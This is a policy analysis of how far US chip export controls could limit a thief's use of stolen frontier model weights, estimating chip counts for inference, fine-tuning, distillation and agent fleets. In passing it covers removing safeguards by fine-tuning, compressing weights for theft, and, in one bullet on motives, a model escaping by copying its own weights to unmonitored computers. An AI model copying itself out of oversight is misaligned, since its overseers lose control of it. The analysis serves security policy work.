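# Tightening Compute Export Controls to Limit the Use of Stolen AI Model Weights

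## What does a thief still need after stealing a model's weights?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of them, suitable software and enough computing power ("compute") can run the model without its developer's permission. American companies own most of the frontier models, the most capable of their time, and China is the thief people most often have in mind. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It adopted these restrictions to slow China's technological progress, especially in military technology, rather than to address theft. But if weights are stolen, a shortage of chips might also limit what the thief can do with them.

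### A very expensive file

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them as the model works through trillions of tokens, until it predicts the next token well.

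A model's finished weights carry the result of all the chips, data and research that went into training it. RAND, an American research organisation, starts from this point in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It cites reported training costs, now dated, of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures leave out most of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, producing artificial training data, and models that were never released. A thief who copies the weights avoids all of this spending, at least for that one model.

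The stolen file is small. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage estimates that a model with a trillion weights takes up a few terabytes, which fits on a hard drive or two. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft.

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights also needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and compute to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

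A thief who steals a model's weights still needs the know-how to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that this know-how sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that weights reveal only some of it. It also reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a stolen model quickly loses value to a thief who lacks the know-how.

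### Training, inference and fine-tuning

Training, inference and fine-tuning, the three main things one can do with a model, require very different numbers of chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips at once. Inference, which means running the trained model to produce output, can take few chips or many, depending on how much of it one does. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper on chips as a tool of AI policy, estimates that a single copy of a model needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips", while a popular service needs thousands. Fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model to change its behaviour or add a skill, typically takes far less compute than the original training. A thief could use it to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

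The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a formula that shows when inference stops being cheap. Leaving out constant factors, the compute a model uses over its life is roughly

N × D + (later training) + d × N × I

where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of questions people ask the model, and I the number of tokens it generates per answer. For a model of GPT-4's class Ord takes N as 10¹², D as 10¹³ and I as 10³. The main training run then costs 10²⁵ units of calculation and one answer costs 10¹⁵, so it takes ten billion answers to use as much compute as the training did. That is a billion people asking ten questions each.

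Answering a few thousand questions with a stolen model takes almost no compute compared with training it, but serving a whole country takes as much compute as the training run, and then as much again. The longer the answers, the fewer questions it takes to match the training compute. An agent (a running copy of a model that works through a task over many steps with tools) might generate a million tokens on one job, and on Ord's formula ten million such jobs would match the training run.

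The developers themselves now use huge amounts of compute for both inference and research and development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, where one equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. OpenAI split its compute that year about evenly between the two uses.

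### Why governments can control chips

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the country's rules for AI chips. Its October 2022 rule barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the machines and software for making such chips. The US government has tightened and loosened the controls several times since.

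*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives several reasons why chips are suited to this kind of control. They are physical, so whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip running one person's calculation is not available for another's. Inspectors can count them and measure their speed. Large collections are hard to hide because they use so much power. For example, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Very few firms can make the chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to the chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

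Once someone steals a model's weights, anyone with a copy of the file can make more for free, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The United States tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

A Biden administration rule of January 2025 proposed extending export controls to model weights, according to Just Security. In June 2026, BIS ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, which Graylin and Rosenwasser describe as the first US use of export controls on an AI model instead of on chips. Such controls restrict companies that obey the law but do little to stop a thief who has already broken it, so the case for limiting the damage after a theft rests on controlling hardware.

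### The argument, and what would test it

Written out in full, the case for using chip controls against a thief has four steps.

1. Stolen weights do nothing without compute. This is plainly true, but how much it is worth depends on how many chips it takes to run a stolen frontier model. If a few dozen will do, almost any government could find them.
2. The uses that make weights worth stealing need a lot of compute. Here one has to ask what a thief can do with few chips, and what needs many.
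3. Export controls can keep that much compute away from the thief. For China this turns on how much compute the country already has and can make, what the rules cover and leave open, how many chips smugglers bring in, and whether other governments cooperate.
4. So tighter controls limit the harm of a theft. Even with everything above granted, this fails if the controls come too late or cost more than they are worth.

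The claim that controls can deny compute has drawn the most open doubt. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Tobias Sytsma's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) is less pessimistic, concluding that export controls can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but may not contain it permanently. Both objections apply only to the claim that controls can deny compute permanently, so someone who wants controls to delay a thief by a year or two can accept them.

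The claim about valuable uses seems at least as open to doubt. RAND put the cost of inference in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than five dollars per million. If one of the worst things a thief could do takes only a few million tokens, no plausible chip control will stop it.

### Ord's version and its condition

Ord argued early on that running costs protect against theft, just after OpenAI had shown that its o1 model did better on hard problems when it used more inference compute on each one. As a rule of thumb, he treats a tenfold increase in inference compute as equivalent to about a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in training compute. Multiplying inference compute by 100 therefore improves a model about as much as multiplying its training compute by 25.

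Suppose, he says, that training stalls at about the level of GPT-4 and all further progress comes from using 100 times more compute at deployment, when customers use the model. The weights would then be worth only what it costs to train a GPT-4-level model, which falls by about a factor of four each year. The thief would still have to pay for the compute to run the model. At anything like the scale on which people use the leading models, that would cost far more than the thief had saved on training.

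Ord's argument applies when the extra compute is used in deployment. Developers can instead use it during training and put the results back into the weights. His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The program played against itself, searching through thousands of possible continuations to improve on its network's initial choice of move. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves chosen with the help of the search, and repeated the cycle many times. The network began with random weights. By the end, it played at about the level of a human professional without any search (a rating of 3,055) and far better than any human with search (5,185). Someone who stole that network could play at a professional level with very little compute, but would need the compute to run the search to reach the higher rating.

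Ord leaves open which way the industry would go, and later figures suggest that it went both ways. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. If half of that went to research and development, that half alone was more than twice the company's entire capacity at the end of 2024. This is loose evidence, because much research compute goes to experiments and never contributes to any model's weights, but it suggests that training hasn't stalled. Ord's point about running costs still holds, but his further conclusion that weights become less worth stealing looks much weaker.

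### Who would steal weights, and why

As of early December 2026, no theft of a closed frontier model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. The nearest cases are leaks. RAND counts one, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time was permanently leaked, and cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The US government has publicly complained about distillation instead, which means training one model on the outputs of another and requires no access to the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation in September 2026. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast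 majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

How much chip controls matter depends a good deal on who the thief is.

China has its own data centres, though they are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. That is still far more than one copy of a model needs, so China could certainly run a stolen model. Controls could affect only how many copies it ran and what other work it gave up to run them.

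Russia has capable hackers but few AI chips. The same is presumably true of North Korea, and RAND cites an allegation that the country spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. Such states may be much better at stealing a model than at using it widely, and they would have to buy or rent most of the hardware for wide use.

A criminal group would have a harder time stealing the weights, since RAND judges that eight of the 38 attack methods it lists are probably beyond anyone below the level of a serious state operation. But it might then need only a few rented servers to use them, and rules designed to keep large numbers of chips out of particular countries would hardly affect it.

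As for motives, the blogger Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, offers a short list that he describes as hastily written, and it is useful partly for what it rules out. He doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to the model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. He also doubts that weights alone teach a rival much about AI research. That leaves:

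- misuse, once fine-tuning has removed the safeguards (Banerjee mentions mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development);
- sale to another state, perhaps for $100 million or more, though he is sceptical that weights would fetch much if free models are only months behind;
- early use of a model its developer has not released, above all one that speeds up AI research;
- publication on ideological grounds;
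- escape by the model itself, copying its own weights to computers that nobody monitors.

Selling or publishing the stolen weights takes almost no compute. Using them to speed up a national research programme might take as much compute as the thief can find, and a chip shortage would limit this use more than any other on the list.

Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission in April that China's reasons for stealing AI had been limited until recently but were growing (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). The main reason, he said, was cybersecurity. The best models had begun to offer a tactical advantage in finding software flaws, and Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available, so if China wanted to know what Mythos could do, "they have to steal it". Theft could also help Chinese industry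 and cut into American firms' markets.

Lohn nonetheless calls the incentives mixed. He thinks Chinese developers compete mainly on reach, by offering free models that are good enough for many purposes, and care less about having the best model. Beijing blocks American AI services, and it may fear that a foreign model, including a stolen one, carries hidden triggers planted by its makers.

Chip controls themselves create another motive for theft, which neither list includes. A country short of chips struggles most with training and the experiments behind it, and a stolen copy replaces both. Tighter controls would therefore make theft more attractive, even though they would leave the thief with less compute to run the model.

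## How many chips does it take to run a stolen frontier model?

Arguments about chip controls often confuse the minimum number of chips that can run a single copy of the model with the number needed to serve many users or agents at once. The minimum depends mostly on memory, while the larger number depends on speed. Estimates that a thief needs a few dozen chips or tens of thousands can both be right, because they can refer to these different uses.

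Developers of closed models mostly don't disclose their models' sizes, so any calculation has to use a stand-in. The best one is Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in July 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion weights and performs somewhat worse overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, two leading American models of that summer. The example here is therefore a hypothetical stolen model that has 3 trillion weights and uses about 100 billion of them for each token. A real closed model might be smaller or several times larger, and the memory figures would change in proportion.

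### The minimum for one copy

AI chips work quickly only on data in their own high-bandwidth memory, so the whole model has to fit there. The memory needed is

(number of weights × bytes per weight) + (working memory per conversation × number of conversations)

A byte is 8 bits, so 3 trillion weights take up 3 terabytes (TB) at 8 bits per weight and 1.5 TB at 4 bits.

Kimi K3 uses only a thirtieth of its weights for each token, which reduces the calculation required but not the memory. In this mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights sit in 896 blocks per layer, called experts, and a small router picks 16 of them for each token. The next token may need a different 16, so all 896 must stay in memory.

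Working memory holds a record of the conversation so far, called the KV cache, so that the chips don't have to process the whole text again for every new token. Its size depends on the model's design. *Kimi K3*, a profile by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 93 layers, of which only 24 keep a record that grows with the text. The other 69 keep a summary of fixed size. The dimensions in the profile imply that the cache for a conversation of 150,000 tokens takes up roughly 2 gigabytes (GB) at 8 bits per number. It would take up about 7 GB if all 93 layers kept a growing record.

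Yotta Labs (2026), which sells computing services, suggests about 2 TB of chip memory for serving Kimi K3, roughly a third more than the 1.56 TB its weights take up. The table applies the same margin to the illustrative model and rounds up to whole servers of eight chips. The memory size of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due to ship in the last quarter of 2026, comes from Spheron (2026), which rents out AI chips.

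| Chip | Memory | 4-bit weights alone | 4-bit, with working memory | 8-bit weights alone | 8-bit, with working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 19 chips | 32 chips | 38 chips | 56 chips |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 11 chips | 16 chips | 22 chips | 32 chips |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 11 chips | 16 chips | 21 chips | 32 chips |

Experience with Kimi K3 matches these calculations. Its file is somewhat larger than the 1.4 TB that 2.8 trillion weights would take up at half a byte each, because Moonshot stores the attention layers and a few other parts at higher precision. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*, an account by a small company that hosts open models, notes that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has 1,536 GB of memory, about 24 GB too little for the weights. Umans therefore needed either two such servers or one with eight B300s, which have 288 GB each.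 Published instructions for the older H200 differ. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a recipe from the makers of a widely used free program for running models, uses two servers, while Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* lists 32 chips for one copy and stores the working memory at 16 bits.

A model of this size runs on 16 to 56 chips. Spheron's spot price for an H200 in mid-November was $3.35 an hour, so renting 16 cost about $1,300 a day. Any government, most companies and many criminals could afford that. The need for compute therefore gives almost no protection against a thief who wants to run only one copy.

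One copy on the minimum hardware may not get much work done, though. Umans' first working setup used 16 B200s and could reliably run only two agents at a time. When the company tried four and then eight, the working memory filled up and the agents stopped making progress. Different software spread each conversation's record over all 16 chips, which gave the same hardware room for about 150 conversations of 150,000 tokens each.

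### What sets the speed

Each token takes one multiplication and one addition for every weight in use, so

calculation per token ≈ 2 × active weights

or about 200 billion operations for the illustrative model. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. On that sum alone, each chip could produce 5,000 tokens per second.

No chip gets near its peak computing speed when generating text for one user, because it must first read the active weights from memory for each token. At 4 bits, 100 billion active weights take up 50 GB. Sixteen H200s, each reading 4.8 TB per second, could together read about 77 TB per second, enough to produce about 1,500 tokens per second. The calculations would occupy the chips for only about 2% of that time.

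The remedy is batching, which means producing the next token for many conversations at once so that they share each read of the weights. Suppose 256 conversations run together on the same 16 chips. Their tokens will collectively use nearly all the experts, so the chips must read the whole 1.5 TB at every step, which takes about 20 milliseconds. Each conversation then gets 50 tokens per second, for a total of about 13,000. Compared with running a single conversation, the chips produce 256 times as many tokens per step while reading only 30 times as much data.

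These figures are upper limits. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 118 tokens per second for a single user on 16 GB300 chips, which could produce many hundreds if memory speed were the only limit. Much of the difference comes from the time chips spend passing partial results to one another in every layer.

Chips can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so calculation speed limits how quickly they get through it. When they generate the answer, the limit is memory bandwidth instead. Large operators often use separate servers for the two jobs.

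Batching also explains why Moonshot advises running Kimi K3 on 64 or more chips, though the model can run on fewer. Moonshot recommends "supernodes", large groups of chips joined by very fast links, citing efficiency. Spread over 64 chips, the weights take up only about 24 GB on each, leaving the remaining memory for conversations. Each chip also has fewer experts to read at every step. A company selling the model to thousands of customers needs this efficiency to keep its costs down, but a thief could still run the model on 16 chips if they accepted a slow, expensive service.

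### What real systems deliver

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published unusually detailed figures for one day of service in February 2025. Its V3 and R1 models, which have 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active, ran on an average of about 1,800 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. In 24 hours, the models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, and each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second. This works out to about 1,070 output tokens per second per chip, counting the chips that only process prompts. At that rate, about 90,000 responses were being generated at any moment.

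The published results for Kimi K3 are far lower, even though they come from newer chips. Lambda, an American cloud company, tested the model on 16 B200s, and Umans tested it on several arrangements of B200s and B300s. All the tests used prompts of 8,192 tokens.

| Test | Chips | Requests at once | Tokens written per second | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | 16 B200 | 32 | 298 | 19 |
| Umans | 16 B200 | 16 | 368 | 23 |
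| Umans | 8 B300 | 16 | 552 | 69 |
| Umans, reading and writing on separate servers | 16 B300 | 64 | 1,163 | 73 |

Kimi K3 needs 2.8 times as much computation per token as DeepSeek's older models and has about four times as many weights, but this explains only part of the gap. DeepSeek had hundreds of servers and software written for its own model, and more than half of its input tokens came from a cache. Umans cleared the cache before every round and ran its tests within a week of Kimi K3's release. Prompt length also matters a lot. Umans cites a test by another company, Wafer, where eight B300s reached 1,568 tokens per second with prompts of about 1,000 tokens and a technique called speculative decoding.

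In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This raised vLLM's single-user speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second. When Umans tried it with eight agents at once on 16 B200s, total output fell by 27%, because checking wrong predictions took up capacity that other agents could have used. Speculative decoding would help a thief finish one urgent task, but it wouldn't necessarily let the same chips run more agents.

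Some published figures look much higher because they count input tokens as well as output. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026) gives 8,047 tokens per second for each GB300 at a speed of 50 tokens per second per user, but most of those tokens are input read from the cache. The test replays real sessions of a coding agent, and SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* puts the median request at 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output. If the median is a fair guide, each GB300 handles one request about every 18 seconds and writes about 25 tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second, an agent spends about 9 seconds writing its answer, then waits for its tools to run and for the next answer to begin, so each GB300 supports roughly one agent.

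Another benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, directly measures how many agents hardware can run. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) reports 2,594 agents per megawatt for the H200. At the chip's rated power of 700 watts, that is a little under two agents per chip. Nvidia says its GB300 systems run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, which would be about 70 per chip.

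Part of the difference between one agent per GB300 and 70 comes from the workload. The launch results for AA-AgentPerf used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* puts the average input at only about 27,000 tokens. Tuning also affects the comparison between chips. Nvidia submitted the GB300 set-up, while Artificial Analysis built the one for the H200. The H200 might do better with as much tuning, which a government with a stolen model and a stock of older chips would certainly attempt.

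### Can a thief shrink the model?

Quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, is the obvious way to run the model on fewer chips. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the minimum number of chips. It also speeds up text generation, because the chips have less data to fetch.

Model quality soon suffers below 4 bits per weight. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far models can be compressed if a long and costly recovery is acceptable. Their method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest entry in a shared codebook. It then does the same to the remaining errors, up to four times. To use the model, someone must then rebuild the full set of weights and train them further to repair the damage.

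On Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, the method reduced storage to 1.15 bits per weight and lowered accuracy by 1.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. That is about a fourteenfold reduction from 16 bits, though the paper reports sixteenfold. The repair used 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of what Alibaba used to train the model. When the team ran the repair on random weights, the result scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

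The result for a larger model, Qwen2-7B, was much worse. At 1.52 bits per weight and with only 50 million tokens of repair training, it scored 48.5 on the same test, compared with the roughly 70 Alibaba had reported for the full model. A leading method designed for running compressed models scored 34.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may compress better still, perhaps by a factor of 160 for one with 70 billion weights. For that estimate, they measured only how closely the rebuilt weights matched the originals, not what the model could do.

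None of this reduces the number of chips much, because the savings apply to the file in storage and the weights return to full size before the model runs. Brown and colleagues say earlier methods could shrink a model that has to run in compressed form by at most about fourfold, from 16 bits per weight to 4, with little loss. Moonshot already releases Kimi K3 at 4 bits, having trained it to tolerate the rounding. A thief could probably compress a stolen 8- or 16-bit model to 4 bits, but would gain little from trying to compress a 4-bit model further.

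### Moving the model to unfamiliar chips

Whoever steals a model's weights doesn't get the engineers who made the model run fast. Kernels, the programs that carry out each step of the calculation on a chip, have to suit both the model's design and the chip. A closed model may have design features that no public software supports, and its developer may have tuned it for Google's or Amazon's own chips.

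The release of Kimi K3 shows roughly how much work this takes. vLLM's developers had to redesign how their program reuses records of earlier text, because the model mixes two kinds of layer. They also wrote their own routines for passing data between chips, which ran 1.7 to 4.5 times as fast as Nvidia's standard ones. Umans had the model running on the day Moonshot published the weights, without Moonshot's help, but it relied on vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, which both supported the model from that day. Someone who stole a closed model would have to do this work alone unless they also stole the developer's serving code.

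Chips other than Nvidia's newest can be much slower when the work is unfinished. AMD (2026) ran Kimi K3 on eight of its MI355X chips on the model's release day. The MI355X has as much memory as Nvidia's B300, but in SemiAnalysis' August ranking it handled 1,622 tokens per second, including input tokens, compared with 6,083 for the B300.

The H200 did far worse. A SemiAnalysis page on Nvidia's older chips lists 35 set-ups tested on 7 August, none with a result at or above 30 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T*, which compares the two chips, has only one result for the H200, 70 tokens per second per chip with one agent, against 11,814 for the GB300.

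Older chips may still be able to run such models. The H200 tests took place only 11 days after the weights came out. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* covers DeepSeek V4, which had been out for longer, and found that the H200 gave about as much performance per dollar as newer chips when there were few users, but fell behind with many because it ran out of memory. Early results also improve very quickly. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report a hundredfold gain in 26 days. Most of that presumably came from fixing a poor start, but it suggests that a capable team needs weeks or months to make these improvements, rather than years.

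The stolen model could do some of the work of optimising code for unfamiliar chips, so those chips delay a thief less than they would have a few years ago. Moonshot says an early version of Kimi K3 handled most of its team's kernel optimisation late in development. Moonshot also had several models rewrite kernels for up to 24 hours at a time, on the H200 and on a chip from another manufacturer, and Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as Claude Fable 5.

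For a model built on American hardware, this problem would be hardest with Huawei's chips, since they have their own programming tools. On paper, the Ascend 950DT is reasonably suited to writing tokens. Spheron lists its memory speed as 4 TB per second, five-sixths of the H200's. The related 950PR has a memory speed of only 1.4 TB per second, which makes it a poor choice for writing tokens, though it could still read prompts.

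### From chips to agents

The figures below are rough totals for a fleet. The lower ones start from Umans' single B300 server, which generated 69 tokens per second per chip. A B300 has about 2.5 times the computing speed of an H100, so this is nearly 30 tokens per second per H100-equivalent. The higher ones start from DeepSeek's 1,070 tokens per second per chip in 2025. Dividing by 2.8, because the illustrative model needs 2.8 times as much computation per token, gives just under 400.

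The lower figures for agents use the estimate of one agent per GB300, or about 0.4 per H100-equivalent. The higher figures divide 400 tokens per second by 30 tokens per second per agent, which gives about 13 agents.

| H100-equivalents | Tokens written per second | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 to 40,000 | 40 to 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 to 400,000 | 400 to 13,000 |
| 10,000 | 300,000 to 4 million | 4,000 to 130,000 |

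The ranges are wide because the evidence varies widely. A fleet of 100 chips would probably be near the bottom of the range, since it has room for only a few copies of the model and can't spread the experts over hundreds of chips as DeepSeek did. A badly tuned fleet of any size could fall below the range, as both sets of tests on B200s did. Someone with 10,000 H100-equivalents and a year to improve the software might get close to the top of the range.

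The number of tasks a fleet can complete depends on how long each one is. A fleet of 1,000 H100-equivalents generates between 2.6 billion and 35 billion tokens a day, enough for 2,600 to 35,000 agent jobs of a million tokens each. If harder problems require the model to reason for ten times as long, the same fleet completes a tenth as many. Developers have been moving toward longer reasoning, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 with its longest reasoning setting as the default. Processing input also takes compute. Vaughan estimates that a single task for OpenAI's coding agent uses 400,000 to 2 million input tokens, counting text that the model rereads at each step.

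Falling inference costs reduce the number of chips needed, but a thief may not get the full benefit. Better software lowers costs on any chip, but much of the rest of the decline comes from new hardware. In vLLM (2026), tests of DeepSeek's models on the B300 generation showed 10 to 20 times the throughput of the H100 generation when the chips both processed input and generated output. A country that can't buy the newer chips misses that gain. Tokens from the best models also don't necessarily get cheaper, because the models keep growing. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, three times RAND's upper limit for the cost of inference in 2024.

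The mix of chips also matters, because H100-equivalents measure calculating speed, while writing tokens depends more on memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for China under earlier export rules, has only about 15% of the H100's calculating speed but faster memory. In 2025, IFP, an American think tank, estimated that it was 20% faster than the H100 for inference. It would take about 6,700 H20s to make up a thousand H100-equivalents, but those chips could write tokens as fast as roughly 8,000 H100s. A national total in H100-equivalents can therefore understate by several times how many agents a country could run.

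## What can a thief do with few chips, and what needs many?

Some uses of a stolen model need a few dozen chips for a few days, while others would need a large share of a country's chips for months. The table ranks nine uses of the illustrative model, which has 3 trillion weights, 100 billion of them active, and generates 30 to 400 tokens per second per H100-equivalent. The training figures are based on chips running at 40% of their peak speed. The workloads are assumptions and could easily be several times larger or smaller, so the figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

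| Use | Assumed workload | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the model | One copy | Tens |
| Advising a weapons programme | 100 scientists, each using a million tokens a day | Tens |
| Fine-tuning | 100 million tokens of training text | Tens to 600, for days |
| Targeted hacking | 100 agents at once | Tens to 250 |
| Distilling it into a smaller model | 100 billion tokens of output, a student with 30 billion weights | 100 to 1,300, for a month |
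| Large-scale reinforcement learning | 50 million attempts at tasks, 100,000 tokens each | 2,600 to 22,000, for three months |
| Serving a national economy | 100 million people, ten answers a day of 1,000 tokens | 30,000 to 400,000 |
| Automating AI research | A programme the size of a leading developer's | Hundreds of thousands |
| Training a successor | One final training run | 10,000 for two months to 800,000 for five |

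A state with a few thousand chips can distill a stolen model and do anything else that takes no more chips than that. Export controls can limit only the uses that need more chips, unless they reduce a country's supply to almost nothing.

### Fraud and propaganda on ordinary hardware

The RAND researcher Prateek Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated how much compute four harmful campaigns would take with small open models. He based each on a real case:

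- fraudulent emails to about 1,000 employees, after a 2015 scam that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million;
- about 65,000 posts in two weeks, after a network of automated accounts active around the Brexit referendum;
- about 100,000 fake nude images, after the DeepNude app of 2019;
- a phone call in a cloned voice, for which the models must understand and answer the victim within a second or two.

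Puri broke each campaign into pieces of text, images and speech, measured the calculation and memory traffic that each piece took on a V100, an older Nvidia chip, and added up the results. Since nobody knows how long the posts would be or how large a model they would need, he used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program picks the unknown quantities at random many times and records the spread of results. For the Brexit case, it picked between 50,000 and 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens, a period of 15 to 30 days and a model with 2 to 30 billion weights. The paper gives the range as the middle 95% of trials in one place and the middle 90% in another, but the difference hardly matters because Puri then widened the range tenfold in each direction to allow for steps he had left out and for more efficient software.

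Much of the estimated compute range for each campaign fell within what a single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, can do, and neither chip is under export control. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost "mere thousands of dollars on eBay", could provide more compute than the upper estimate for every campaign. Stricter limits would also restrict ordinary science. Puri estimates that the compute for one protein-structure experiment could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

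Puri studied only models with fewer than 30 billion weights, so his results don't show that a thief could run a stolen frontier model on such hardware. He also concedes that nobody has fully proven that models that small can carry out the campaigns. Ten V100s hold at most 320 GB, about a fifth of what the illustrative model's weights take up at 4 bits.

A frontier model would also need few chips for this, because the posts take few tokens. A campaign of 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each takes 10 million tokens, which the single B300 server in Umans' tests could generate in about five hours. However, if a free model on a desktop computer can already do the job, stealing a frontier model adds little. Chip controls don't prevent this kind of harm, whether or not anyone steals weights.

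### Study and expert advice

A thief needs one running copy to study a stolen model, and no AI chips to inspect its architecture. With that copy, the thief can measure the model's abilities, search it for hidden triggers and look for weaknesses in the versions that the developer still sells. Banerjee adds that if the developer trained the model on its internal documents, a thief could extract trade secrets by asking the right questions.

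Advising a weapons programme takes almost as little compute. A hundred scientists who each use a million tokens a day together need about 1,160 tokens per second, which two to three of Umans' servers could supply. Such a programme depends far more on laboratories, materials and skilled people than on chips. Puri similarly argues that an attacker might need very little compute to cause a catastrophe with a pathogen.

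### Why fine-tuning is cheap

Training a model takes about

6 × active weights × training tokens

operations. Two of the six go into reading the token, as when the model runs normally, and the other four into working out how to change the weights. If the developer trained the illustrative model on 30 trillion tokens, the run took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, roughly a thousand books, takes 6 × 10¹⁹, or 300,000 times less. That is about 42 hours of calculation for one H100.

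Fine-tuning needs so little text because the original training already supplied the language, the facts and most of the skills, and the new examples mainly change how the model uses them. Even to repair widespread damage in a heavily compressed model, Brown and colleagues used only about 0.01% of the original number of training tokens.

The number of chips a thief needs depends on memory rather than calculation. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because it stores several extra numbers for each one. For this model that comes to 48 TB, the memory of 600 H100s. Other methods leave the original weights fixed and train a small number of new ones, so they need little more memory than running the model. Anyone who has a model's weights can also cheaply remove its safeguards.

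A few hundred chips are enough to change a stolen model's behaviour or adapt it to a narrow field. Making it much better at long, difficult tasks usually takes reinforcement learning, which requires far more compute.

### Hacking

Hacking uses many more tokens than propaganda, but each attempt is still cheap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) let recent models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt at its private hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. In similar tests by the security company Irregular, most hard challenges cost up to $20 per attempt and a few cost nearly $100.

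More tokens raise the success rate, with diminishing returns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, or about five points per doubling. If a thief had half as many chips and halved the tokens for each attempt, the success rate would fall by about five points, so a chip shortage does little to protect any single target.

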